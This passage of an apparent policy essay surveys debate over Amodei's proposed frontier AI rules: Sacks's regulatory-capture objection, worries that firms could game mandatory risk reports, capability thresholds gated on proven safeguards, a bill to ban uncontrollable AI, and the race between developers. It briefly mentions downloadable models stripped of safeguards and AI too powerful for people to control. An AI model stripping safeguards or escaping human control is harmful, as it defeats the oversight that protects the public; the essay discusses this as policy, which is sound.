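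David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of this objection. The exemption has a drawback, since safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks may still be right that a high cost of entry would protect Anthropic from new competitors, whatever Amodei's motives are.

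The rules might also fail to bind anyone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that a company could easily game a compulsory risk report, and that the tests developers already run on their models don't necessarily stop anything. He adds that companies have not given outside evaluators quite the access they promised.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This fits the keeper's problem better than a fixed wait, because a developer that found better ways to guard its models could move on sooner. But it depends on measuring the capability gap, which Kinniment and colleagues find is getting harder.

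Some politicians want to stop the captive's growth altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build such systems first and that careful developers can build AI safely.

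All of these limits are voluntary for now. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats will control Congress in 2027, but AP expects them to struggle, partly because Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, and two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei says the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months.
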